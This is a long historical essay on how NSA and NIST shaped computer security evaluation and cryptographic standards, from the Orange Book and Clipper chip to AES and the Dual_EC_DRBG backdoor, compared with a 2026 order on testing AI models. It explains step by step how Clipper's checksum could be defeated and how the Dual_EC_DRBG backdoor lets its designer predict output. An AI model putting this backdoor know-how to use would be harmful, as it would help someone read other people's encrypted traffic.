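In 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies and their contractors to have C2-level controls by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. The order, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", seems to have worked, although later than planned. The centre completed 17 evaluations in 1994, more than in its first five years combined. Most were for C2 or B1, which manufacturers could often reach by adding features to an existing product.

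By then the centre had lost the independence that Walker had negotiated. From 1985 NSA gradually merged it with the agency's communications security work, and by 1991 it was a small office that dealt with manufacturers, while other NSA staff did the evaluations. NIST could not easily take over. According to the National Research Council, it relied on NSA for technical help and had agreed not to compete with the Orange Book. The council recommended that a private non-profit foundation evaluate products for civilian users.

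### The Common Criteria and private laboratories

NSA's centre accepted only American products, so France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain developed their own criteria, and an American manufacturer that wanted to sell in Europe might need two evaluations. In the late 1990s the United States and its allies adopted a shared set, the Common Criteria, and agreed to recognise one another's results. By 2015, 17 countries were conducting evaluations and nine more accepted them.

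The United States also stopped using government staff for most of the testing. In 1997 NIST and NSA set up the National Information Assurance Partnership. Manufacturers chose and paid a private laboratory that NIST had accredited, and the partnership checked the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. NSA later took over the partnership, while NIST continued to accredit the laboratories.

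Private laboratories could take on more work than a small government office, but they had a financial reason to please the manufacturers. The outside auditors that six AI companies promised to hire in December 2026 will be in a similar position.

The Common Criteria at first required as much paperwork as the Orange Book. From the late 1990s, independent researchers found and publicised flaws in commercial software, and their work showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American partnership announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of specific features.

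Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because it led researchers and manufacturers to spend years on features that customers never used. But he credits it with making manufacturers take security more seriously. Most operating systems now have the features that C2 required, although they might have added them anyway.

His account is based on public sources and does not cover NSA's internal discussions. But he describes manufacturers' complaints at length, and in none of them does a manufacturer accuse NSA of using its access to their designs to find weaknesses for its own spying. They complained about slow work, inexperienced staff and requirements that did not suit the market. A civilian agency could also have been slow and had inexperienced staff, though it might have written criteria that more businesses wanted.

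### Why NSA wanted to see cryptography papers

In 1977 the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, received a letter warning that presenting papers on new kinds of cipher at its upcoming symposium could violate the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for NSA. The Senate committee that investigated DES accepted that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead. According to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro 2026), Martin Hellman presented his students' work himself because a tenured professor would be better protected if he got into trouble.

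The government did have one clear power to stop publication. A 1951 law allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. In 1978 it sent such an order to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. The order gave no reasons and no end date, and Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how the device worked. After protests and considerable press coverage, the Patent Office withdrew the order that June.

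In 1980 NSA also told the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that funds much academic research, that two grant proposals could lead to results too dangerous to publish. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher, and NSA offered to discuss funding the work itself. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own, pointing out that it already sent NSA its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment.

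Inman took the unusual step of arguing his case in public. According to *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, he said that people outside NSA worried that the government had too much power over their work on codes, while his own concern was "that the government has too little". *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains this concern. A published paper could give foreign governments a cipher that NSA could not break, or alert them to a weakness in the one they were using. It could also help them attack American codes, which stayed in service so long that NSA still had some equipment from soon after the Second World War and was designing machines to last until 2030.

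There was also a strong security argument for open research. American businesses increasingly depended on electronic communications, and a foreign government might be able to cause economic chaos by tampering with them. Good ciphers would help prevent this, but businesses were unlikely to get them if the research stayed secret.

Inman also had a legal problem. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional. Unless Congress passed a new law, NSA would need researchers' cooperation.

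### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit their papers, but rejected the idea, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance for the work, so NSA could not show them its evidence.

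They recommended a voluntary trial instead. After consulting the relevant professional societies, NSA would say which subjects it was interested in. Authors would send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the outcome.

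Davida was the only member of the group to vote against this. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the government needed to control research.

The compulsion he feared did not happen. By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the result. But NSA worried that the scheme let journals consider papers while it was still reviewing them, so someone could publish a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, before its reviewers could react. The figures do not show whether this risk was serious, because they cover only authors who chose to cooperate, and those authors may have been the least likely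 to cause trouble.

NSA was not always the part of government that wanted secrecy. Landau (1988) describes three Israeli researchers who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any secret information. They had already presented it at conferences when their American patent application led to a secrecy order. NSA apparently helped get the order lifted.

The voluntary programme was still running in August 1989, when a spokeswoman said that NSA approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received. The figure appears in a news report, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, about a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, that NSA did not want published. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and distributed it over a computer network. Merkle said he disagreed with Gilmore's action, but Gilmore had not broken any criminal law and Xerox decided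 not to sue.

After that the scheme seems to have faded away without a formal end. It had suited a field of a few dozen people who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year. As academic cryptography grew in the 1990s, NSA could not have read every paper before publication. Inman also changed his mind later. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have taken more interest in how quickly the researchers could make their ciphers available.

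### How AI testing compares

The June 2026 order on AI has features of both schemes:

| | Orange Book | Review of papers | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is submitted | A product, its design documents and test results | A manuscript | Access to a model for up to 30 days |
| Who sets the criteria | NSA's centre, in public | NSA, case by case | Treasury, NSA and CISA, in a classified process |
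| Cost of declining | No rating, and in theory fewer government sales | None | No penalty in the order |
| Pace of change | A new product every three to six years | A finished paper changes little | A new model within months |

Slow evaluation is an even bigger problem for AI than it was for computers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had Mythos 5 by June, so several new models would come out during an evaluation at the Orange Book's pace. A 30-day test fits between releases but leaves little time to build new tests or settle disagreements. Developers can also change a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools after the test. The result might then be as little use as a C2 rating for a computer whose owner has since connected it to a network.

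Although the Orange Book's criteria were public, manufacturers argued with evaluators for years about what they meant. Developers will find it harder to argue about what a classified benchmark means, and outsiders will not be able to take part. In this respect the order is more like NSA's review of research papers, in which the agency explained its objections only as far as secrecy allowed.

Declining to take part appears to carry little penalty in all three cases, but in two of them the government had other powers it could use. An inventor who ignored NSA's review programme could still receive a secrecy order from the Patent Office. An AI developer can decline to join the testing scheme, but the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could use export controls to make a company withdraw its models. Developers may therefore cooperate because they fear the consequences of refusing,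 even though the scheme is officially voluntary.

The comparison with the Orange Book does not hold for what the tests measure. A high Orange Book rating meant that a computer protected its owner, so manufacturers wanted one and could advertise it, whereas a high score under the order means that a model could help someone attack other people's computers. Weak customer demand would not undermine this testing, since its purpose is to warn the government and those who might be attacked. But developers have less reason to want the result, and some may prefer not to know it.

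Testing a model also differs from reviewing a paper, because NSA could judge a manuscript by reading it, while testers have to run a model to learn what it can do. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a published paper. The government can therefore still act if the first test misses something, except with open-weight models, which are as hard to recall as a paper.

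Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to review because the field was small, NSA understood it well and few papers caused problems. The field of closed frontier models is also small, with only a handful of companies building them, and NSA understands hacking, though it lacks similar expertise in biology. But problem cases probably won't stay rare, because more models will pass any fixed threshold for hacking ability as they improve. NSA will then have to either designate most new models or keep raising the threshold.

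## Did a law giving civilians authority keep NSA out?

In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress gave the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) authority over the security of the government's unclassified computers. President Reagan had given NSA much of that authority three years earlier, and Congress wanted to limit NSA's role. But the bureau still lacked the cryptographers it needed. For several years NSA went on deciding the most important questions about public encryption standards, and the civilian agency issued the results under its own name. That changed only in the late 1990s, when the civilian agency found other experts to rely on.

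### Reagan's directive

In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It covered classified information and also "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It made NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and communications, with power to review and approve all standards in the field. NBS could issue computer security standards only if a steering group of senior officials approved them. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo, later obtained by a privacy group, in which NSA admits that it had "engineered" the directive.

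Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found that every one was vulnerable to fraud, abuse or error. Only two gave their staff adequate training. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, Warren Reed (1985), a GAO director, told Congress that the directive was a step in the right direction. But he warned that nobody had defined "sensitive", which might include flight safety records or the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. He also expected trouble over the number of military members on the committee that would write the detailed policies, as 12 of its 22 members came from defence or intelligence agencies.

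In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that extended the "sensitive" category to economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of NBS, told Congress the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Companies that sold access to news and legal databases feared that NSA would restrict what they could offer. The president of one, Mead Data Central, said no "magical transformation" took place when someone typed unclassified information into a computer.

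Banks had a separate complaint about NSA's 1985 announcement that it would stop endorsing new DES products after 1987. NSA wanted industry to switch to a secret cipher that it would control. The bankers thought that DES was still secure and that switching would be expensive. They also worried that NSA might control the keys and that they could not use a secret American cipher abroad.

Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the 1986 policy in March 1987 while negotiating with Congress over a bill to replace much of the directive. The bill's sponsor, Representative Dan Glickman, described the aim as "civilian preeminence". NSA's director, William Odom, objected that NBS would duplicate work NSA was already doing.

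### What the Act gave each agency

U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) became law in January 1988. It made NBS, which became NIST that year, responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computer systems. The secretary of commerce could make those standards binding on agencies. The president could overrule the secretary but had to do so personally and notify Congress. The Act also created an advisory board, with members from industry and at least one from NSA.

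NSA kept control of classified systems, and the Act also excluded systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. NSA was an adviser on all other systems. NBS had to draw on NSA's technical guidelines to the extent that NBS found them suitable. The 2026 order on AI roughly reverses these roles, since NSA's director decides and NIST advises on the design of the test.

*Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, says "the final authority" for these standards rests with NBS. But it also records Kammer telling the committee that NSA had some technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

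The money Congress expected to spend would not have changed that. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new duties would cost NBS $4 million to $5 million a year, assuming help from NSA's computer security centre. It also expected civilian agencies to need about 250 specialists, at $60,000 a year each, to evaluate systems and train others. At that rate, the whole estimate for NBS would have paid for only 70 to 80 specialists, and each took two to three years to train.

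NSA's overall budget was secret, so an exact comparison is difficult, but both agencies behaved as though the gap between their budgets was large. In the early 1990s, a NIST representative told GAO that NIST could not develop or evaluate ciphers for federal standards without help. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), a history of the two agencies' relationship, reports that NIST's computer security division was short of money for decades.

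### The 1989 memorandum

The Act directed NIST to use NSA's advice but did not specify how the agencies should work together. In March 1989, Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and William Studeman, NSA's director, signed a memorandum that set this out. Kammer was the son of two NSA employees and, according to Kostyuk and Landau, cared deeply about protecting intelligence and law enforcement interests in cryptography.

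The memorandum required NIST to ask for NSA's help on all matters concerning cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical procedures that ciphers use. NIST also had to accept NSA's Orange Book ratings of commercial computers without evaluating the products again. A Technical Working Group, with three members from each agency, would review new security techniques before the public heard about them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and it could go from there to the president through the National Security Council. Neither agency could act on the disputed matter until it was resolved.

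Each agency had three members and the same right of appeal, but the arrangement favoured NSA. Delay usually hurts an agency trying to issue a standard more than one trying to stop it. The secretary of defense was also likely to win a national security argument against the secretary of commerce.

Within weeks, GAO's Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that the memorandum seemed to give NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. The Act let the president overrule a standard after the secretary of commerce had issued it, with notice to Congress. Under the memorandum, the president could stop a standard before it was issued, and Congress might never find out. NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research projects. Socolar answered that NSA could still cause long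 delays to work that NIST thought worthwhile. But he added that the wording might matter less than how firmly the Commerce Department used its authority.

The department did not use its authority very firmly. According to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), neither NIST nor NSA had appealed a dispute to the secretaries by late 1993, although their members on the working group had disagreed at several meetings. NSA did not need to appeal, because NIST's leaders gave way.

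A case from 1989 shows why the agencies disagreed. NIST wanted to write a standard to help DES users generate keys that nobody could guess, but it dropped the project after NSA disapproved and withheld its help. According to a NIST memorandum, NSA's chief concern was that the standard would help private companies manage their keys better and so improve their security. NSA had been asked to help protect information, but it refused here because the standard might give too much protection to people whose messages it could want to read.

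### The Digital Signature Standard

DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so two people who have never met need a safe way to share one. Public-key cryptography, which academic researchers introduced in the 1970s, gives each person two matched keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to send its owner a secret, such as a DES key for a longer conversation. The owner can also use the private key to sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. RSA, the best-known method, can be used for both encryption and signatures.

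NBS had asked for public-key methods in 1982 but ended the project at NSA's request. NIST tried again in 1989, and its members of the working group preferred RSA because it could both sign documents and exchange keys. NSA left RSA off its list and designed its own algorithm, which could sign documents but not exchange keys. Kostyuk and Landau report that Kammer overruled his own staff and accepted NSA's choice.

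A signature-only standard made some sense for a government worried about encryption. It would let agencies prove who had sent a document without giving the public a convenient way to keep messages secret. GAO found that NSA and the FBI had objected to a standard for key exchange for this reason.

NIST proposed the Digital Signature Standard in August 1991. It did not disclose that NSA had designed the algorithm until a group of computer professionals sued for the records. Most private-sector comments were hostile. IBM, Apple, Microsoft and others had already bought licences for RSA, and they expected to have to support one system for the government and another for everyone else. They also pointed out that RSA checked signatures faster, which matters because people may check a signature many times after it is made. NIST agreed to allow longer keys, but the advisory board that Congress had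 created in 1987 voted to tell NIST's director that the standard had grave problems.

NIST adopted it anyway in 1994. Four years later it revised the standard to allow RSA as well.

### How the Clipper chip worked

NSA had meanwhile found a way to offer strong encryption that the government could still read, called key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. NIST rejected NSA's 1990 proposal because the algorithm was secret and needed a special chip, while NIST wanted a public one that could run in software. In April 1993 the Clinton administration overruled NIST and directed it to write a standard for the technique. The public first learned of it that month from the New York Times.

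The device was called the Clipper chip, and its main use was to be in telephones. It scrambled calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The system worked as follows:

1. Each chip contained an identity number and its own secret "unit key". Two government offices, one in NIST and one in the Treasury, each held a component of that key. Neither component was any use without the other.
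2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key, and Skipjack used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It added its identity number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data to detect errors or tampering. It then encrypted the whole package with a "family key" that all the chips shared, and sent it with the call. This 128-bit package was the law enforcement access field.
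4. The receiving chip opened the field with the family key and worked out what the checksum should be. If it did not match, the chip refused to decrypt the call.
5. Police with legal authority to listen could record the call and use the family key to read the chip's identity number. They then asked the two offices for their components, rebuilt the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the conversation.

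The fourth step was meant to stop people from using Skipjack without the field that gave the police access. But the receiving chip did not have the caller's unit key, so it could check only the checksum and could not verify that the field contained the session key.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that the 16-bit checksum could be defeated. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a random field had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A cheat could feed random fields to his own chip until it accepted one, then send that field with the message. The recipient's chip would accept it too, but the police would find only a meaningless identity number and a useless key. On the prototype Blaze tested, finding a field took less than an hour on average, which is too long for the start of a telephone call but practical for a stored file or an electronic message.

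The attack did not break Skipjack or expose honest users' calls. People who wanted to hide from the police could do so more easily by encrypting their messages with another cipher first. Blaze's work mattered more as evidence about secret design. NSA had developed the system over more than three years, and an outsider found a basic flaw in it soon after getting a chance to test it. An open review would probably have caught the flaw while it was still easy to fix, since each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the work of finding a false field.

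### The case for escrow

The FBI was legitimately worried because digital networks, mobile telephones and encryption were making court-approved wiretaps harder. In 1992 it proposed a law requiring telephone companies to preserve its ability to listen. If strong encryption became standard in ordinary telephones, police with a court order might still be unable to understand the calls they intercepted.

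Clipper was a serious attempt to deal with this. Splitting the unit key prevented any one corrupt official from decrypting calls alone. Clipper would also have protected users from everyone except the government better than DES did. Its 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as DES's 56-bit key. A machine as fast as the one the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 would have needed about 400,000 years to try them all, compared with nine days for DES. Someone who trusted the courts and feared business rivals or foreign spies could reasonably have preferred a Clipper telephone to an ordinary one.

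The argument was weaker on whether escrow would catch criminals. Clipper was voluntary for the public, so it would mostly have exposed criminals who did not bother to use something else. Trade associations counted about 16 companies in six foreign countries that sold encryption products, some using DES or RSA. Compulsory escrow might have closed this gap in the United States, but the administration did not propose it. It is also hard to judge how badly encryption was hurting investigations at the time, because the FBI declined to brief GAO on the subject and GAO did not assess the claim.

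NIST asked for comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. The opponents included cryptographers, computer security experts and civil liberties groups. Businesses had little reason to expect foreign customers to buy telephones whose keys the American government held. In February 1994 NIST nevertheless approved the system, an NSA design it had rejected four years earlier, as the Escrowed Encryption Standard. Nobody could build the system from the published standard, because it specified neither the Skipjack algorithm nor the method of splitting the keys.

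Few people outside the government bought Clipper products. Kostyuk and Landau argue that the episode also unfairly damaged NIST's reputation, because outsiders did not know that its staff had fought for RSA. The working group met in secret, so the public saw only that NIST had issued the standards and blamed it for them.

### Moving exports to the Commerce Department

NSA also influenced which ciphers Americans could sell abroad. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption products as munitions, under the same law as weapons. The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, usually on easier terms. Through its technical review, NSA decided whether a product was a munition or a dual-use good and whether a company could export it. The detailed criteria were mostly classified.

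Companies generally could not export DES products for keeping messages private, except to banks and foreign subsidiaries of American firms. From 1992 they could get faster approval for some mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A DES key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. An industry association estimated that the American share of the foreign market for such software could reach $3 billion to $5 billion a year by 1997, though the association had an obvious interest in a high figure. In one case, American firms could not sell a fast encryption chip to a German company, so the company had one made in Japan. American companies could then buy products containing the Japanese chip.

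In January 1992, the State Department proposed transferring its control over mass-market software to Commerce because it thought controlling something on sale everywhere was impossible, but NSA appealed and won.

In November 1996, Clinton finally ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department. Exporters gained a civilian licensing office and could sell 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop products with key recovery, a looser form of escrow. The Defense Department still reviewed applications, so NSA kept its influence over them, and the Justice Department gained some too. The move therefore changed less than its supporters had hoped.

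The government relaxed export controls much more in 2000. By then Congress was considering several bills to limit the controls, which had also become less useful to NSA. Foreign governments were using stronger ciphers, and fibre-optic cables were harder to tap than older links. Kostyuk and Landau report that NSA had decided to concentrate on breaking into networks and studying who communicated with whom. It accepted looser export rules in return for extra money from Congress for this work. Commerce had been in charge for more than three years by then, which suggests that NSA's change of priorities mattered more than which agency issued the licences.

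### The open competition for AES

By 1997, DES needed replacing, and NIST took a very different approach to its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It published draft criteria, asked for comments and settled the criteria after a public workshop. Then it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher that could use keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Trying every 128-bit key at the speed of the 1998 machine would take about 10^20 years, or roughly eight billion times the age of the universe.

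At first it was not clear that NIST had the expertise to run such a competition. Few academics came to its first workshop, so it began holding its meetings alongside academic conferences, including one in Rome. Fifteen complete entries qualified, and only one had exclusively American authors.

The entrants and other researchers then tried to break one another's ciphers and published what they found. Soon after Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, Magenta, six cryptographers wrote a paper attacking it. They included Biham and Shamir, who had published differential cryptanalysis. NIST reported publicly on each stage and in 1999 chose five finalists. It compared them on security, cost, simplicity and how well they ran in hardware and software.

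Cryptographers were nervous about NSA's part in the competition, and many would have refused to trust the winner if NSA had entered a cipher. NIST also worried that NSA might tell it of a classified weakness in an entry, which would have forced it to reject the cipher without saying why. NSA submitted no cipher and reported no classified weakness. Its reviewers joined many others in studying the five finalists, and none of the public attacks found a serious flaw in any of them.

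NIST picked Rijndael, the work of two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the federal standard in 2001. The table compares it with the three earlier standards:

| Standard | Who designed it | What outsiders could examine | NSA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1977 | IBM | The cipher, but not the reasons for its design | Advised on the design and urged a shorter key |
| Digital Signature Standard, 1994 | NSA | The algorithm | Designed it and excluded RSA |
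| Escrowed Encryption Standard, 1994 | NSA | Neither the cipher nor the key-splitting method | Designed it |
| AES, 2001 | Two Belgian researchers | The cipher, its design and the published attacks | One reviewer among many |

The 1987 Act applied to both Clipper and AES, so the law does not explain why AES turned out so differently. The best explanation is that NIST no longer depended on one source of expertise. In the 1970s IBM had been unusual in employing cryptographers, but by the late 1990s most large technology companies did, and universities in North America, Europe and Asia had active research groups. NIST could ask all of them to attack a cipher and could judge the results in public, even though its own staff was still small.

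But NSA had also become easier to work with. It had previously filled its leading seat on the joint working group with someone from the side of the agency that intercepts messages, but in September 1997 it gave the seat to Brian Snow, technical director of the side that protects them. NSA might have resisted AES much harder ten years earlier, so the AES competition is not a clean test of whether openness alone can restrain a security agency.

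AES satisfied both agencies. Standards bodies around the world adopted it for wireless networks, web browsing and banking, and a study that NIST published estimated its benefit to the American economy at $250 billion. In 2003 NSA approved the cipher for protecting classified information, but only in equipment that NSA had certified.

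## What did a secret backdoor cost the civilian standards agency?

The AES competition gave NIST a good reputation among cryptographers, which the agency put at risk within five years. In June 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm from NSA. Whoever chose two constants in the algorithm could arrange to predict its output, and so read messages that relied on it. Researchers explained this publicly in 2007, but NIST kept the algorithm until 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST then rewrote its rules and hired more cryptographers. Most of the world kept using its standards, though people became more suspicious of anything NSA had been involved in.

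### How the backdoor works

Encryption needs random numbers, because a key that someone can guess is useless. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so software stretches it into a long stream of numbers that should look random. Some of these numbers become secret keys, and others are sent unencrypted, such as those a browser and a website exchange when they start a secure connection. An eavesdropper who sees the unencrypted numbers must not be able to work out the secret ones.

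Dual_EC_DRBG gets its numbers from an elliptic curve, here the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. A rule for adding points combines any two into another point on the curve, and rP means r copies of the point P added together. A computer can calculate rP almost instantly, even when r has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find r from P and rP.

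The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number s, called its state. If x(A) means the x-coordinate of a point A, each step goes as follows, in the version that two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, analysed:

1. The generator calculates r = x(sP).
2. It calculates x(rQ), drops the top 16 of the 256 bits, and outputs the other 240.
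3. It replaces s with x(rP) and starts again.

Suppose an attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ, and sees one output. The 16 missing bits have 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, and the attacker tries them all. For about half of them, x³ + ax + b has no square root modulo p, so the curve has no point with that x-coordinate. That leaves about 32,000 candidate points. One of them is A = rQ, or its mirror image, which works equally well. The attacker multiplies every candidate by d, and for the right one

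dA = d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.

The x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state. The attacker can find the right candidate by checking which one correctly predicts the next output. In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, another 16 bits of output were always enough. The attacker can then calculate every later number until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

A suitable d exists for any P and Q on this curve, so the danger depends on whether anyone knows it. An outsider would have to compute d from P and Q, which is a hard problem. But a designer who picks a secret number e and sets Q = eP can easily calculate d from e. An honest designer can rule this out by using a one-way function to derive Q from a published text. Anyone can repeat that calculation, and the designer cannot pick a text that produces a chosen Q.

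### How NIST came to approve it

A banking committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, started work on the standard in 1998 and added Dual_EC_DRBG in 2003. Few academics saw the drafts, because ANSI charges for membership and for copies of its standards. Kostyuk and Landau think this was a clever route for NSA to choose, since academics play a large part in reviewing NIST's own proposals.

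The United States also took Dual_EC_DRBG to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft without it. The American delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the algorithm, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). ISO published a standard containing it in 2005.

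NIST was poorly placed to judge NSA's design. It had four cryptographers at the time and no expert on elliptic curves. One of the four, John Kelsey, wrote in a draft of the section on such generators, "here's the limit of my competence", and asked for help from someone such as "one of the NSA guys". NIST's published documents did not identify NSA as the designer.

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson worked for the security company Entrust and had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop. He replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, which would mean that someone had picked an e. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

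Members of the ANSI committee raised the possibility of a backdoor in 2005. NSA replied that it had generated the points in "a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. As a compromise, NIST added instructions for generating new points but advised against doing so, and it would certify only products that used the original ones. Kelsey told an advisory board in 2013 (*800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*) that NIST knew of nobody who had generated their own. A company that did so would have lost the certificate that government customers wanted.

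NIST had another chance to fix the algorithm in 2006, when researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that its output was not quite random. The obvious remedy was to output fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the backdoor. If the generator dropped half of its 256 bits, for example, an attacker would have to try 2^128 values instead of 2^16. But NSA told NIST the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, described the exchange in his contribution to an outside review, VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

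A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more useful. In the original version, users could mix in fresh data between requests for random numbers, which often stopped an attacker from predicting the generator's later output. The revision restored the attack by adding a calculation at the end of each request, although the attacker still had to guess any fresh data. The official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have done this more simply without helping an attacker.

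### The warnings

Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had discovered the backdoor by January 2005. They applied for patents on using it to give police access to messages and on ways to prevent the backdoor, but did not announce their discovery. The application, which clearly explained the attack, went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, but hardly anyone noticed until December 2013. Because the American patent office had sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review, Bernstein and colleagues conclude that NSA knew about the backdoor by April 2005 at the latest.

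Shumow and Ferguson presented their analysis at a cryptography conference in California in August 2007. They took care not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, and said they did not know whether the designer knew of one. That November, Schneier (2007) told readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the algorithm "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm.

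Most academic cryptographers then forgot about Dual_EC_DRBG. The standard offered three other generators, and Dual_EC_DRBG was thousands of times slower than those, so they assumed nobody would choose it. But more than 50 certified products included it. It was also the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to software developers, so developers could use it without choosing it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default, and that the company's business staff, not its technologists, had made the decision.

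### What the evidence shows

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on the leaked documents, which described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The Times did not name Dual_EC_DRBG at first, but it wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers found in 2007. Within days NIST told users to stop using the algorithm and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the algorithm from its recommendations in April 2014.

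The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| NSA designed the algorithm and supplied P and Q | NIST's own account |
| NSA blocked a safer way of choosing Q | Johnson's email of 2004 |
| NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | Leaked NSA documents |
| NSA planted this backdoor on purpose | The Times's account of classified memos, and inference from the rest |
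| NSA paid RSA Security to make the algorithm its default | Reuters' report |
| NSA kept d and used it to read messages | Inference; nobody has published d or a message that NSA read with it |

Dickie George had helped evaluate DES and was technical director of NSA's defensive side when NIST approved the algorithm. In May 2014, he said NSA had wanted the algorithm for its own use and had expected nobody else to want something so ugly and slow. This innocent account fits NSA's request to certify existing devices, but it does not explain why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or why it would pay a company to give the algorithm to other people.

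George also said that nobody had yet demonstrated the attack in practice with points they had chosen themselves. But a team that included Bernstein and his co-authors had posted such a demonstration a month earlier. They put points with a known d into four software libraries and attacked secure web connections with a cluster of 16 processors. The attack took under three seconds against one version of BSAFE and about an hour against another. Against Microsoft's library it took about three hours if the attacker had recorded only one connection. The demonstration shows that someone with d could have read real traffic, but not that NSA did.

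Web connections usually reveal only 224 random bits in a row, fewer than the 240 in a full output, so the attacker has to guess the other 16. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random to make connections reveal more bits. It would have cut the attacker's work by a factor of about 65,000, and BSAFE included it as an option. Bernstein and colleagues found no convincing security reason for the extra bits, but this evidence is also circumstantial, and in such cases "you never really get absolute proof" (*The strange story of “Extended Random”*).

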